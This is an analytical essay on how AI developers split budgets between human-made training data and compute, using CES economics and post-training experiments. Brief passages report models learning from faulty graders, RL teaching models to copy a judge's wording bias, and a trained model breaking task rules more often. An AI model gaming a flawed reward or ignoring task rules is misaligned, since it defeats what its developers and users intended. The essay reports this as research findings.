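When s is near 0, the developer uses human data and compute in nearly fixed proportions. The two inputs are complements when s is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. When s equals 1, the formula becomes H^a × C^(1−a), and the developer always spends a share a of its budget on human data.

To find the cheapest mix, let p be the price of a unit of human data and q the price of a unit of compute. The last dollar spent on each input must add the same amount of output, or the developer could gain by moving a dollar from one to the other. One more unit of human data adds Y^(1−r) × aH^(r−1), and one more unit of compute adds Y^(1−r) × (1 − a)C^(r−1). Dividing each by its price and cancelling the common factor gives

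aH^(r−1)/p = (1 − a)C^(r−1)/q

which rearranges to

H/C = [a/(1 − a) × q/p]^s

Multiplying both sides by p/q gives the ratio of spending:

pH/(qC) = [a/(1 − a)]^s × (p/q)^(1−s)

For example, a developer might have $60 million to spend on tasks at $2,000 each and compute at $500 per block, with a = ½. A task costs four times as much as a block, so q/p = ¼.

With s = 0.5, H/C = (¼)^0.5 = ½. The developer buys 20,000 tasks for $40 million and 40,000 blocks of compute for $20 million, which is $1,000 of compute per task.

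With s = 2, the ratio of tasks to blocks of compute is H/C = (¼)² = 1/16. The developer buys 6,000 tasks for $12 million and 96,000 blocks for $48 million, so it spends $8,000 on compute per task.

The next table shows output if the developer divides the $60 million differently, as a percentage of the highest output possible for each value of s.

| Share spent on tasks | Output, s = 0.5 | Output, s = 2 |
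|---|---|---|
| 4% | 9% | 93% |
| 20% | 42% | 100% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 67% | 100% | 78% |

The 4% row is Mechanize's example of a lab that buys $100 tasks and spends $2,400 of compute on each. With s = 0.5, that lab loses 91% of its possible output, so it wastes most of its money. It loses 7% with s = 2. The best shares depend on the choice of a and the units, so they can't show what a real lab should spend. But the output a lab loses by spending too little on tasks depends heavily on s, which Mechanize asserts is low without measuring it.

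Spending equal amounts on tasks and compute loses 10% in both columns. A developer that doesn't know s could do much worse.

### Why similar costs don't prove complementarity

If labs spent $2,400 on each task and $2,400 on its compute, and both figures rose together every year, that would fit Mechanize's forecast, but it wouldn't show that s is below 1. In the formula above, a developer whose budget doubles while prices stay the same buys twice as much of both inputs, whatever the value of s.

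Vendors' pricing could produce the same pattern. Mercor sets some prices by what the result is worth to the customer. If a vendor knows that a lab will spend thousands of dollars on compute for a task, it can ask for a higher price without putting in more hours.

Task quality is a further complication, because H counts units of human data and Mechanize is mainly concerned with how good each one is. Suppose a developer spends v on making each task and k on its compute, and that what the model learns from a task is proportional to v^b, where b is between 0 and 1. If learning adds up across tasks, a budget B pays for B/(v + k) tasks and total learning is proportional to v^b/(v + k). That is highest when

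v = k × b/(1 − b)

With $2,400 of compute per task, the best price depends on how much better a task gets when the developer pays twice as much for it:

| Extra learning from doubling the price | Best price per task |
|---|---|
| 5% | $180 |
| 10% | $380 |
| 20% | $860 |
| 41% | $2,400 |

The best price rises in proportion to compute in every row, as Mechanize predicts. But it equals the compute cost only if doubling the price makes the model learn 41% more from each task. If learning also rises as a power of compute (k), the elasticity of substitution between price (v) and compute is 1, so they are neither complements nor substitutes.

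A developer can estimate the gain from extra review. The six-engineer review priced earlier would cost $900 a task. If 30% of purchased tasks were broken, as in SWE-Bench Pro, and the review caught every fault, with avoiding wasted compute as its only benefit, it would break even at $900 ÷ 0.30 = $3,000 of compute per task. That is much less than the $8,960 in the first row of the late-2026 table but more than the $1,600 in the second. Training with a bad grader can also give a model bad habits, so the review may be worthwhile below $3,000.

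A change in the price of tasks relative to compute would be better evidence about s, the elasticity of substitution between them, than the similarity of their costs. If tasks became relatively more expensive, their share of the budget would rise with s below 1 and fall with s above 1.

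## What more human data adds to model performance

A developer deciding whether to buy another thousand tasks can estimate their benefit most directly by training copies of one model on different amounts of human data and comparing their scores. Most published experiments of this kind use small models and cheap data. They show that a model that already partly has a narrow skill can get most of the gain from a few examples, but they reveal much less about how much the ten-thousandth legal task would improve a frontier model.

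### Measuring the return

To isolate the effect of human data, the developer has to hold compute fixed. Suppose it has enough compute for 320,000 rollouts. It trains one copy of the model on 500 tasks with 640 rollouts each, another on 1,000 tasks with 320 each, and a third on 2,000 tasks with 160 each, then gives all three the same test. If every task got 320 rollouts instead, the third copy would use four times as much compute as the first, and some of its higher score would come from the extra compute. To measure the effect of data quality, the developer keeps the number of tasks the same and changes how carefully people make them.

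The results are easiest to read on a chart whose horizontal axis has equal steps for each doubling of the number of tasks. A straight line on that chart means that every doubling adds the same number of points:

score = a + b × log₂(number of tasks)

If b is 3 points and a task costs $1,000, the cost of a point doubles with each step:

| Purchase | Cost of the new tasks | Points gained | Cost per point |
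|---|---|---|---|
| From 1,000 to 2,000 tasks | $1 million | 3 | $333,000 |
| From 2,000 to 4,000 tasks | $2 million | 3 | $667,000 |
| From 4,000 to 8,000 tasks | $4 million | 3 | $1.33 million |

For the next task, the cost per point is price × number of tasks × 0.69 ÷ b, which is about $460,000 at 2,000 tasks. The developer can calculate the cost of a point from compute the same way, by holding the tasks fixed and adding rollouts, then buy whichever is cheaper.

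A slope of 3 points is hard to detect on a small test. If a model tries each of 150 test tasks once and passes 30%, the standard error is 3.7 points. A developer would need about 1,900 tasks to reliably distinguish two models that differ by 3 points, or somewhat fewer if it compares the models task by task.

### Early experiments on demonstrations and preferences

OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT experiment showed that a modest amount of human data can greatly improve a model's answers. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Post-training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the compute that OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3. But the experiment compared using all of the human data with using none of it, so it doesn't show how much performance improves with each additional amount of data.

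Later that year Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, did vary the number of comparisons. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers instead. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, these models did little better than chance, so a buyer who stopped at 1,000 would have wrongly concluded that comparisons were useless. Above 2,000, more comparisons helped models of every size, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

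Meta's spending on Llama 2 in 2023 fits that result. Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540 because it had decided that tens of thousands were enough, but it went on to collect more than 1.4 million comparisons. The reward model's accuracy was still rising with new data when Meta published its results.

The same year, in *LIMA*, Chunting Zhou and colleagues trained a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 demonstrations, most of them picked from sites such as Stack Exchange. Human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time. In a test on a smaller model, raising the number of Stack Exchange examples from 2,000 to 32,000 did not improve the answers. But adding 30 conversations, a new kind of example, to LIMA's original 1,000 raised the share of excellent replies in multi-turn chat from 45% to 76%.

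Zhou and colleagues concluded that models learn almost everything in pretraining, and that demonstrations mainly teach style. Later work found that this holds better for chat than for harder skills. *A Survey of Scaling in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning keeps improving with more demonstrations, typically by the same amount with each doubling, as in the formula above.

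### Dividing a budget between demonstrations and preferences

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, varied the number of training examples from 100 to 20,000, and also varied the share that were demonstrations. They did more than 1,000 training runs on Llama and Qwen models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The tasks were summarising, giving helpful answers, following instructions and doing school mathematics. For the preference stage, they trained the models directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model.

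With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone gave the best results. With more examples, a larger share of preference comparisons worked better. In three of the four skills, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did as well as 20,000 examples, three-quarters of them demonstrations. At the $0.67 per comparison that Raghavendra and colleagues cite for human work, and assuming demonstrations cost the same, the larger set would cost about $10,000 more.

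Training on preferences alone worked badly, especially in mathematics. The untrained model usually answered without showing steps, so preference training had little step-by-step reasoning to reinforce. Moving less than 10% of the budget to demonstrations fixed this and improved results on school mathematics by 15% to 20%.

Compute added little to the cost at this scale. Training on 10,000 examples took an hour on a chip that rents for $1.75 an hour, or about $0.0002 per example, while even the cheapest human demonstration would cost $0.50. The recommended split may not apply to expert data, because the mathematics examples came from GPT-4o and the human prices are for crowd work. An expert might need hours for a demonstration but minutes for a comparison, which would favour preference data even more.

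### More compute on the same tasks

For reinforcement learning, researchers have measured the return to compute much better than the return to tasks. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 chip-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. It trained on about 52,000 mathematics problems, going through them repeatedly, and took tests on 1,000 others. Its pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

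pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent so far, and M is the compute that produces half of the total gain. B sets how steep the curve is, and was about 2 for their best method. With B = 2, the curve gives:

| Compute | Share of the total gain | Added by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| M ÷ 2 | 20% | 14% |
| M | 50% | 30% |
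| 2M | 80% | 30% |
| 4M | 94% | 14% |
| 8M | 98% | 4% |

A developer at the bottom of this table gains almost nothing from more rollouts on the tasks it already has. New tasks might raise the ceiling, but Khatri and colleagues left the amount of training data to future work. A curve can also flatten for reasons other than exhausted tasks. In one comparison, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 with no new human data. A developer should rule out faults like low precision before ordering more tasks.

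Most training runs stop before performance levels off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that a straight line and an S-curve both fit such runs very well. Forecasts from these fits were reliable up to about twice the compute used for fitting in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. It is therefore hard to predict from a curve that is still rising where performance will level off.

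### Reusing tasks

Tan, Geng and colleagues came closest to the ideal experiment in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025). They kept the total amount of training the same and varied the number of different mathematics problems, repeating smaller sets more often. Repeating each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but at 100 repeats the model overfitted and did worse on new problems.

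The full collection had about 50,000 problems. If the fixed total was that size, using each problem 25 times would take about 2,000 different problems. At $1,000 each, buying 2,000 problems instead of 50,000 would save $48 million with no significant loss on this test.

Tan and colleagues also fitted a curve that could mislead a buyer, because each use of a problem counts as a separate training sample. Each time the number of samples doubles, the error rate falls by a fixed percentage, about 8% for a model with 72 billion parameters and 3% to 4% for one with 7 billion. The larger model finished with an error rate of 39%, so the next doubling would lower it by about 3 percentage points. But doubling the samples also doubles the compute, and repeated problems worked about as well as new ones, so a developer could get most of those 3 points by training for longer on the problems it already has.

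The result is for one subject, and the same training barely improved scores in coding and science. Larger models got worse at logic puzzles. One founder made a similar point about the market to Barber and Denain, saying that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't help as much with other skills.

### Training on a single problem

The most extreme result comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model repeatedly on one problem, and its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems instead raised the score to 35.9%, and training on 7,500 raised it to 36.7%.

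One of the training problems that worked well was to find the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. Before training on it, the model could already do nearly all of the problem and mainly got the last step wrong, a cube root. After training, its scores rose in geometry and number theory too, though it is hard to see how the problem could have taught it either subject.

Wang and colleagues then kept the problem the same but changed the answer in the grader, a rare test of data quality at a fixed quantity. They tested on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, where the untrained model scored 36.0%.

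| Answer the grader accepts | Score after training |
|---|---|
| 12.8, the original and slightly inexact answer | 74.8% |
| 12.7, which is more exact | 73.4% |
| 929725, which is absurd | 64.4% |
| 4, which is wrong but which the model sometimes gives | 57.0% |

Grading against a plausible wrong answer did more harm than grading against an absurd one. A model almost never writes 929725, so it gets no reward and learns nothing, but it sometimes writes 4, and the grader then rewards a mistake. Likewise, in a purchased task, a grader that accepts bad work can be worse than one that rejects everything.

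Even training on the absurd answer greatly improved the model. A training term that encourages varied output raised the score by 27 points on its own, with no reward for correct answers. Much of the gain from the full set of problems also came from fixing the format of the answers. The model evidently had mathematical ability that it wasn't using.

Other experiments support this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model failed before reinforcement learning and solved afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 tries at each. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that, in several cases, starting a base model's answer with the right words improved performance as much as reinforcement learning did. No opening worked for Llama-3.1-8B, so the effect depends on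 the model's pretraining data.

Training on one problem also saved less than it seems to. Wang and colleagues first trained on all 1,209 problems to find those on which the model's success varied most, though many of the others also worked fairly well. The model then needed about 1.9 million rollouts on the sail problem to reach its best score. That many rollouts is affordable when a tiny model is writing short answers, but at the $2.50 to $5 per rollout estimated earlier for a frontier agent, it would cost $5 million to $10 million.

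Adding problems helped more when the model had already learned to reason. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a model trained on long worked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. One problem added 6.9 points, four added 9.4, and 16 added 10.5. The full set had a larger lead than it had with the other models. On the AMC, a high-school mathematics competition, the model scored 71.6% after training on one problem and 80.6% after training on all 1,209. This model is a better guide to frontier models than the untrained Qwen models are, because frontier models have had far more post-training than even this one.

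### More environments

A developer can also add variety by buying new environments. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that models need new environments, not just more tasks in the same ones, to cope with unfamiliar rules.

*EnvFactory* (2026) describes training three small Qwen models in 50, 75 and 85 machine-made environments. All three got better at using unfamiliar software tools as the number of environments rose. The second increase helped less than the first, which the paper presents as a sign of diminishing returns. But the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10. Measured in doublings, the first was more than three times as large, so the second would help much less even if every doubling brought the same gain. The range is also narrow for a developer that plans on thousands of environments, as *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports for training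 on professional work.

In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026), training on 20,000 synthetic problems of four types improved a Llama model's math performance more than training on 25,000 real coding-contest problems. The sets differ in origin as well as variety, so variety may not explain all of the difference.

Choosing environments to suit the model may matter as much as their number. *EnvHarness* (2026) compares three types of coding environment, with a budget of 300 for each. Ordinary benchmark environments led to a score of 52.1% on SWE-bench Verified, and generated ones to 50.4%. Environments aimed at the model's current weaknesses led to a higher score than either. The model learned by keeping written notes, with no change to its weights, so the advantage could be larger or smaller in reinforcement learning.

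### Expert tasks on larger models

The best evidence on expert tasks comes from Surge AI, which sells them. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, in a simulated customer-support department for a seller of computer parts. The model made one pass through 1,000 tasks with expert-written rubrics, attempting each 16 times. Its pass rate rose from 25.4% to 36.8% on 150 other tasks from the same environment, and from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, an outside benchmark of long office and software tasks.

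Barber and Denain found prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. At those prices, the 1,000 tasks would cost $200,000 to $2 million, or $18,000 to $176,000 for each of the 11.4 points gained. This is an average, and a buyer deciding whether to order more needs to know what the last points cost.

Nobody can work out from one run how much the last 500 tasks added. If each task added the same amount, the last 500 cost the same per point as the first 500. If each doubling of the number of tasks added the same amount, starting from a single task, the last 500 added only 1.1 points, at $88,000 to $880,000 per point. The published scores fit both cases, but the cost per point of the last 500 tasks is five times higher in the second. Mehta and colleagues credit the gains partly to the quality of the tasks, but they left a comparison with simpler rubrics or synthetic tasks to future work.

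In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) tested whether different kinds of expert tasks teach different things. They trained separate copies of a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model on Surge datasets for coding, following complex instructions, office tools, charts and documents. Gains on the twelve main benchmarks ranged from 4.5 to 13.8 points.

Other tests of the same copies showed little or no gain. The coding copy improved by 5.2 points on one set of software problems, but its score on SWE-bench Verified fell by 0.5 points, within the margin of error. The chart copy gained 11.2 points on Surge's chart benchmark when it could run code to measure the bars and dots, but only 0.2 points without those tools, so it had learned to measure charts with code but had barely improved at reading them directly.

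Faulty tests can also understate the gain from human data. After AI models audited and corrected the document benchmark's rubrics, the measured gain rose from 13.8 to 18.6 points. A developer using the original rubrics would have overestimated the cost per point by about a third.

### Why developers buy so much if a few examples can be enough

Drawing out a skill a model already has takes very little human data. One problem was enough for some Qwen models, and LIMA used 1,000 examples. Once the model uses the skill reliably, similar examples add little. Developers of frontier models got most of these easy gains years ago.

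Tasks must meet stricter requirements to teach a model a new skill. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds in controlled experiments that reinforcement learning adds real ability only when pretraining has covered the skill thinly and the tasks are at the edge of what the model can do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) shows that this edge can move. After training in stages, Qwen models could solve some problems that they had previously failed in all 256 attempts.

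Training can add little to what a model can do. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), a model trained to search for information could then answer 5 questions that it had failed in 64 attempts before training, but it lost the ability to answer 1 other. A copy trained to imitate examples gained 3 questions and lost 7. None of these studies shows how many tasks a model needs to learn a new skill. But because the limit of what a model can do shifts as it improves, a developer has to keep buying harder tasks, even if each batch is small.

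Covering many professions probably takes the most human data, and how much depends on how far training in one field helps in another. Mehta and Chen provide the most useful test. A copy of their model trained on document tasks, and never with office tools, gained 8.0 points on an office automation benchmark. That was nearly two-thirds of the 12.7 points gained by the copy trained on office tools.

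The training transferred mostly as a habit of looking things up. The untrained model often started work without opening the inbox where a colleague had left instructions, and both copies did this less. The office copy also broke task rules less often than the untrained model, but the document copy broke them more often, in 40.0% of tasks compared with 34.7% for the untrained model. One task, for example, was to send statements to clients, with instructions in the inbox not to send any below a minimum balance. Training on documents can teach a model to read such instructions, but office tasks that penalise broken rules seem better for teaching it to obey them.

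If professional rules transfer this badly, each field needs its own tasks. A developer that wanted 1,000 tasks in each of 200 specialities would need 200,000 tasks, which would cost $200 million at $1,000 each. It would pay much less if general habits accounted for most of the performance and 100 tasks per speciality were enough to teach the rest. Returns also fall separately in each field, so a developer that has bought enough contract law tasks can still get a good return from its first tasks in tax law.

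So the large purchases and the one-example results can both make sense, but the purchases don't prove that returns are high. A developer that never trains a model without a given batch of data, for comparison, can't tell whether that batch helped.

### From small models to frontier models

The general pattern of the results probably holds for frontier models. Returns to both demonstrations and reinforcement learning diminish in many experiments. Tan and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models learned more from each sample, although this advantage grew more slowly above about 32 billion parameters.

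The quantities are much less likely to carry over. A frontier model already solves most of the problems in these experiments, and would learn nothing from those it solves, however many it had. It can still learn plenty from harder problems. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports that the best frontier model Surge tested met every expert-written requirement in only 40.4% of 75 requests. The limit of 25 repeats is also uncertain, since it comes from mathematics problems with short answers. An agent working in a mailbox might memorise where everything is after far fewer repeats, or might fail in new ways each time.

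A developer can measure the return on its own purchases by training a second copy of the model on a random half of the tasks, with twice as many rollouts of each, and comparing the two copies. For a set like CoreCraft's, the second run would take another 16,000 rollouts, which would cost $40,000 to $80,000 at $2.50 to $5 each. The comparison would show what the other 500 tasks added before the developer spent $200,000 to $2 million on 1,000 more.

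## Replacing human work with compute

Developers can use chips to make training data as well as to train on it. Models can now compare ordinary answers, apply rubrics and build simple environments, at costs from a fraction of a cent to a few dollars. They are much worse at deciding what a good piece of professional work must contain, and developers still pay people to decide this.

### Comparing answers

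Developers began replacing human judges with models several years ago. In Constitutional AI (2022), Anthropic had a model pick the less harmful of two answers using written principles. RLAIF (2023), from Google, compared training on equal numbers of human and machine labels and found similar results. But a machine label costs far less, so this comparison doesn't show which kind of label gives better results for the same budget.

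Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (*Human or Synthetic?*, 2026) instead kept spending on human and synthetic data equal. They trained three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) to give helpful answers and to summarise Reddit posts. Each model first learned to imitate the better answer in each pair of answers, then trained on the preferences. The budgets for each source were $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000, with an extra $13,000 budget for human data.

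The human pairs for helpfulness came from three existing collections: Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, Nvidia's HelpSteer3 and Stanford's SHP. The human pairs for summarising came from OpenAI's TL;DR dataset. Banerjee and colleagues priced each human pair at $1.30, based on an earlier project that paid crowd workers at least $60,000 for about 39,000 to 45,000 samples.

For the synthetic pairs, a small Llama-based model wrote the conversations or posts, with two candidate answers for each. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, then voted 32 times on which answer was better, and the majority vote became the label. Each pair cost 1.02 cents for helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summarising. Voting accounted for nearly all of the cost. Writing the helpfulness conversations cost about $16, while judging them cost $1,053, or about 0.03 cents a vote.

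At these prices, $1,000 buys 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs. Another model evaluated the results by judging how often each trained model's answer beat a reference answer.

At budgets up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as every human collection. Most of the gain came from the first few hundred dollars, after which more synthetic data helped little or did harm. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 budget. One small model wrote all the examples, so the later ones probably added little new information.

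HelpSteer3 did little at small budgets, but results kept improving as the budget grew. At $13,000 it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, though not for Olmo. On summarising, human data never caught up. Llama reached 59% with $13,000 of human pairs and 72% with the best synthetic set. Qwen could already summarise fairly well, and small amounts of human data made it worse:

| Spent on human summarising pairs | Pairs | Qwen's win rate |
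|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 41% |
| $100 | 76 | 33% |
| $300 | 230 | 20% |
| $1,000 | 769 | 28% |
| $7,800 | 6,000 | 42% |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | 52% |
| $15,600 | 12,000 | 53% |

The $1.30 price is a rough guess, but a more accurate estimate would hardly change the result. Human pairs would have to cost 3 cents each for 10,000 of them to cost $300.

Mixing the two sources didn't help either. Banerjee and colleagues tried mixtures, spending 95% to 99% of the $13,000 budget on human pairs. Llama's win rate on summarising was 52% to 56% with every mixture, lower than with the best set from either source alone.

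The quality of the human data varied a lot. Training on SHP made all three models worse. SHP infers preferences from Reddit votes, so nobody was commissioned to provide them, whereas HelpSteer3's annotators followed written guidelines. The price of a synthetic pair excludes the cost of post-training the models that wrote and judged it, including any human data used to train them.

The win rates depend on a model's judgement too. Two of the researchers checked 50 comparisons per skill, and the model's choices matched theirs 66% to 78% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time on helpfulness and 60% on summaries, so the model agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other.

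The cost gap is similar for simpler labels. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. A crowd worker's label cost 8.3 cents, while a label from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost about 0.1 cents. Classifiers trained on $28 worth of GPT-5.2 labels (24,774 labels) did better than those trained on $316 worth of human labels (3,800 labels).

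People still had to design the labelling and test the classifiers. Annotators in a pilot rarely agreed when asked a single question about hostility, so the researchers split it into whether the comment mentions immigrants and whether it portrays them negatively. GPT-5.2's advantage also depended on that split.

Human labels can contain consistent mistakes too. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026), students labeled opinions in restaurant reviews. Two of the annotators marked an aspect as neutral whenever the reviewer hadn't mentioned it, when they should have left it blank.

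These experiments provide little evidence about expert judgements, because a model that succeeds with TikTok comments may not be able to judge a cancer treatment plan. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the cost of an oncologist's labelling at up to $500 an hour, with some tasks taking several hours. A model that replaced the oncologist could save more than $1,000 a label on those tasks.

### Writing demonstrations

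A strong model can write demonstrations for a weaker one to imitate. The largest example for office work is in *WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), whose system generated 112,686 tasks in 612 occupations. A teacher model then did each task. One task was to choose a supplier of shipping cartons using demand forecasts and price quotes. The demonstrations averaged 63 tool calls and 136,000 tokens.

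Imitating them raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model's Elo rating from 879 to 1565 on a benchmark of professional work. A 100-point lead in Elo means winning about 64% of comparisons. Adding more tasks continued to help the larger models, but smaller ones stopped improving sooner.

Even at the best models' list prices, given earlier, a demonstration of this length would cost at most about $7. That would pay an expert at $150 an hour for less than three minutes. The whole set would cost about $800,000, compared with $51 million if experts spent three hours on each task. (Both figures leave out the cost of building the tasks.)

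Many generated demonstrations are unusable. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on training a model to query data with code, describes filtering more than 100,000 generated attempts down to 15,100. The filters removed code that didn't run, then empty or incomplete results, then answers that other models judged not to fit the question. At that rate, each accepted demonstration takes about seven attempts. If WorkFactory's teacher had the same failure rate, an accepted demonstration would cost nearly $50, still much less than three hours of an expert's time.

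A better teacher model helps a lot. When Zeng and colleagues tested two teachers on the same tasks, the stronger one added 235 Elo points, enough to win 79% of comparisons. But a company that has the best model has no stronger teacher to use, so this method is more useful for catching up with the leading models than for surpassing them.

Some companies also refuse to learn from rivals' models. According to 虎嗅网, in July 2026 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, ruled out imitating competitors, which is one reason the company buys so much data from outside experts.

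### Applying a rubric

Models now do most of the grading in reinforcement learning because human grading would be too slow and too expensive. If an expert at $150 an hour needed five minutes to grade each rollout, grading the 320 rollouts in Mechanize's calculation would cost $4,000, more than the price of nearly any task. At that speed, grading Beam's 100 million rollouts would take 8.3 million hours, or about ten months of work for all of Mercor's experts at their mid-2026 pace.

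Medicine has the most evidence on how much accuracy developers lose by using a model instead of experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) covers 13 studies in which models agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. The figure can depend on how researchers count agreement. One model judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51%.

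Agreement between models and human graders also depends on the type of work. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement of 82% to 93% for structured work, such as extracting facts from records, and 64% to 79% for summaries and reports. On complex reasoning, models agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another, so hiring a physician to grade might not make the grades more consistent.

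Models may judge emotional support better than untrained people do. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compares two model judges with the average of two clinically trained raters and reports agreement of 0.63 to 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lay raters agreed with each other at only 0.08 to 0.27 on a similar scale.

A judge's consistent mistakes do more harm in training than its random ones, which tend to cancel out over many rollouts. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), a model judge agreed with medical experts at 0.65 on the same kind of scale. When they disagreed, the judge tended to rely on how closely an answer's wording matched the reference answer, and often missed errors of context. If a judge always favours familiar wording, reinforcement learning will teach the model being trained to copy it.

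### Writing a rubric

Models are much worse at writing rubrics than at applying them. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) tested how well model judges could pick the better answer in 1,147 pairs, using either rubrics they had written themselves or rubrics from human annotators. The best systems picked the right answer about 58% of the time with their own rubrics, and the human rubrics improved accuracy by 27%. Most of the human rubrics had only four to six criteria.

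The models' rubrics missed requirements that the user hadn't stated. For example, a walking tour for elderly people should include rest breaks and accessible routes, and an explanation of blockchain for grandparents should avoid jargon. Extra compute helped judges that used human rubrics much more than judges that used their own.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose hard pairs, including many where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs. It could be larger in specialist fields, where the unstated requirements are professional ones. In *RubricRAG* (2026), models writing health rubrics captured the general aim but missed detailed clinical criteria. They did better when shown human rubrics for similar questions, so one expert rubric can improve many model-written ones.

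Handshake AI has built one of the better automatic methods for writing rubrics. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system drafts five rubrics and tests each on answers from a strong and a weak model. It keeps the draft whose criteria best separate the two models, looks for missing requirements, and removes criteria that weak answers can satisfy. The rubrics' scores matched those from expert rubrics 9% better than the next best automatic method's did. Handshake sells expert work, so it has a reason to call expert rubrics "the gold standard", though it would also benefit from cutting its own costs.

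The compute for such a rubric is cheap. If each draft of the rubric has 15 criteria, testing five drafts on eight answers three times each takes 1,800 verdicts. With short answers and a small judge model like Qwen-3-32B, those verdicts would cost about $1, compared with $150 for an hour of an expert's time.

But the method assumes that the strong model's answers are better. Suppose a new model invents legal citations and the old one doesn't. The old model would pass a criterion against invented citations more often than the new one, so the system might delete the criterion as misleading. An expert would see that the new model needs to be trained on it.

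A bad rubric can be worse than none, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). Replacing half of an expert's criteria with a model's guesses is therefore risky, even though the saving per task looks large.

### Building environments

Environments are easiest to generate when a program can check the result. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a model building them for tasks such as planning a trip. The model collects data on hotels, restaurants and sights, then writes tools to search it. It creates an easy task with a solution and a checking program, then makes the task harder step by step.

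One such task is to plan a three-day trip starting from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's meals must cost less than 350. A plan that meets all the conditions is hard to find but easy to check, although the check doesn't measure whether anyone would enjoy the trip.

DeepSeek kept the tasks its model solved at least once in 100 tries, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments, or about 5% of its tasks for training agents. These tasks were not easy. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 62% of a sample on the first try, and an earlier DeepSeek model solved 12%. Reinforcement learning on these tasks alone improved results on three outside tests of tool use, while training on only search and coding tasks did not.

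By September 2026 DeepSeek had gone much further. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes training a model to make its own tasks, with rewards for difficulty and correctness, though the model is still "far from perfect" at this. For coding tasks, one agent designs the work, another sets up the software, several others attempt it, and an inspector looks for faults and loopholes. If each task takes ten agent runs at $2.50 to $5 each, the range estimated earlier for frontier models, it would cost $25 to $50, compared with the usual $200 to $2,000 for an expert-written task.

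DeepSeek credits essentially all of its post-training gains to this generated material. The new model solved 74.2% of the problems on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, up from 54.4% for its predecessor, and 54.8% on an office-automation benchmark, up from 37.7%. But it also had a new design and new pretraining data, so the generated tasks can't account for the whole improvement.

The process also used human work that DeepSeek didn't order from vendors. Its employees and partners used the model in their jobs and volunteered records of their sessions, including the model's failures, which the system turned into environments. For semiconductor engineering, *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a similar method that starts from real work scenarios reviewed by experts. In both cases, people supply the initial material and models generate more from it.

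Data generated without human work has been effective for training web research agents. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba trained a research agent without human annotation, and *QUEST* (2026) describes an open family of agents trained on fully synthetic tasks. Both report results competitive with leading systems. The facts these tasks require are already on the web, whereas records of a law firm's negotiations are mostly private.

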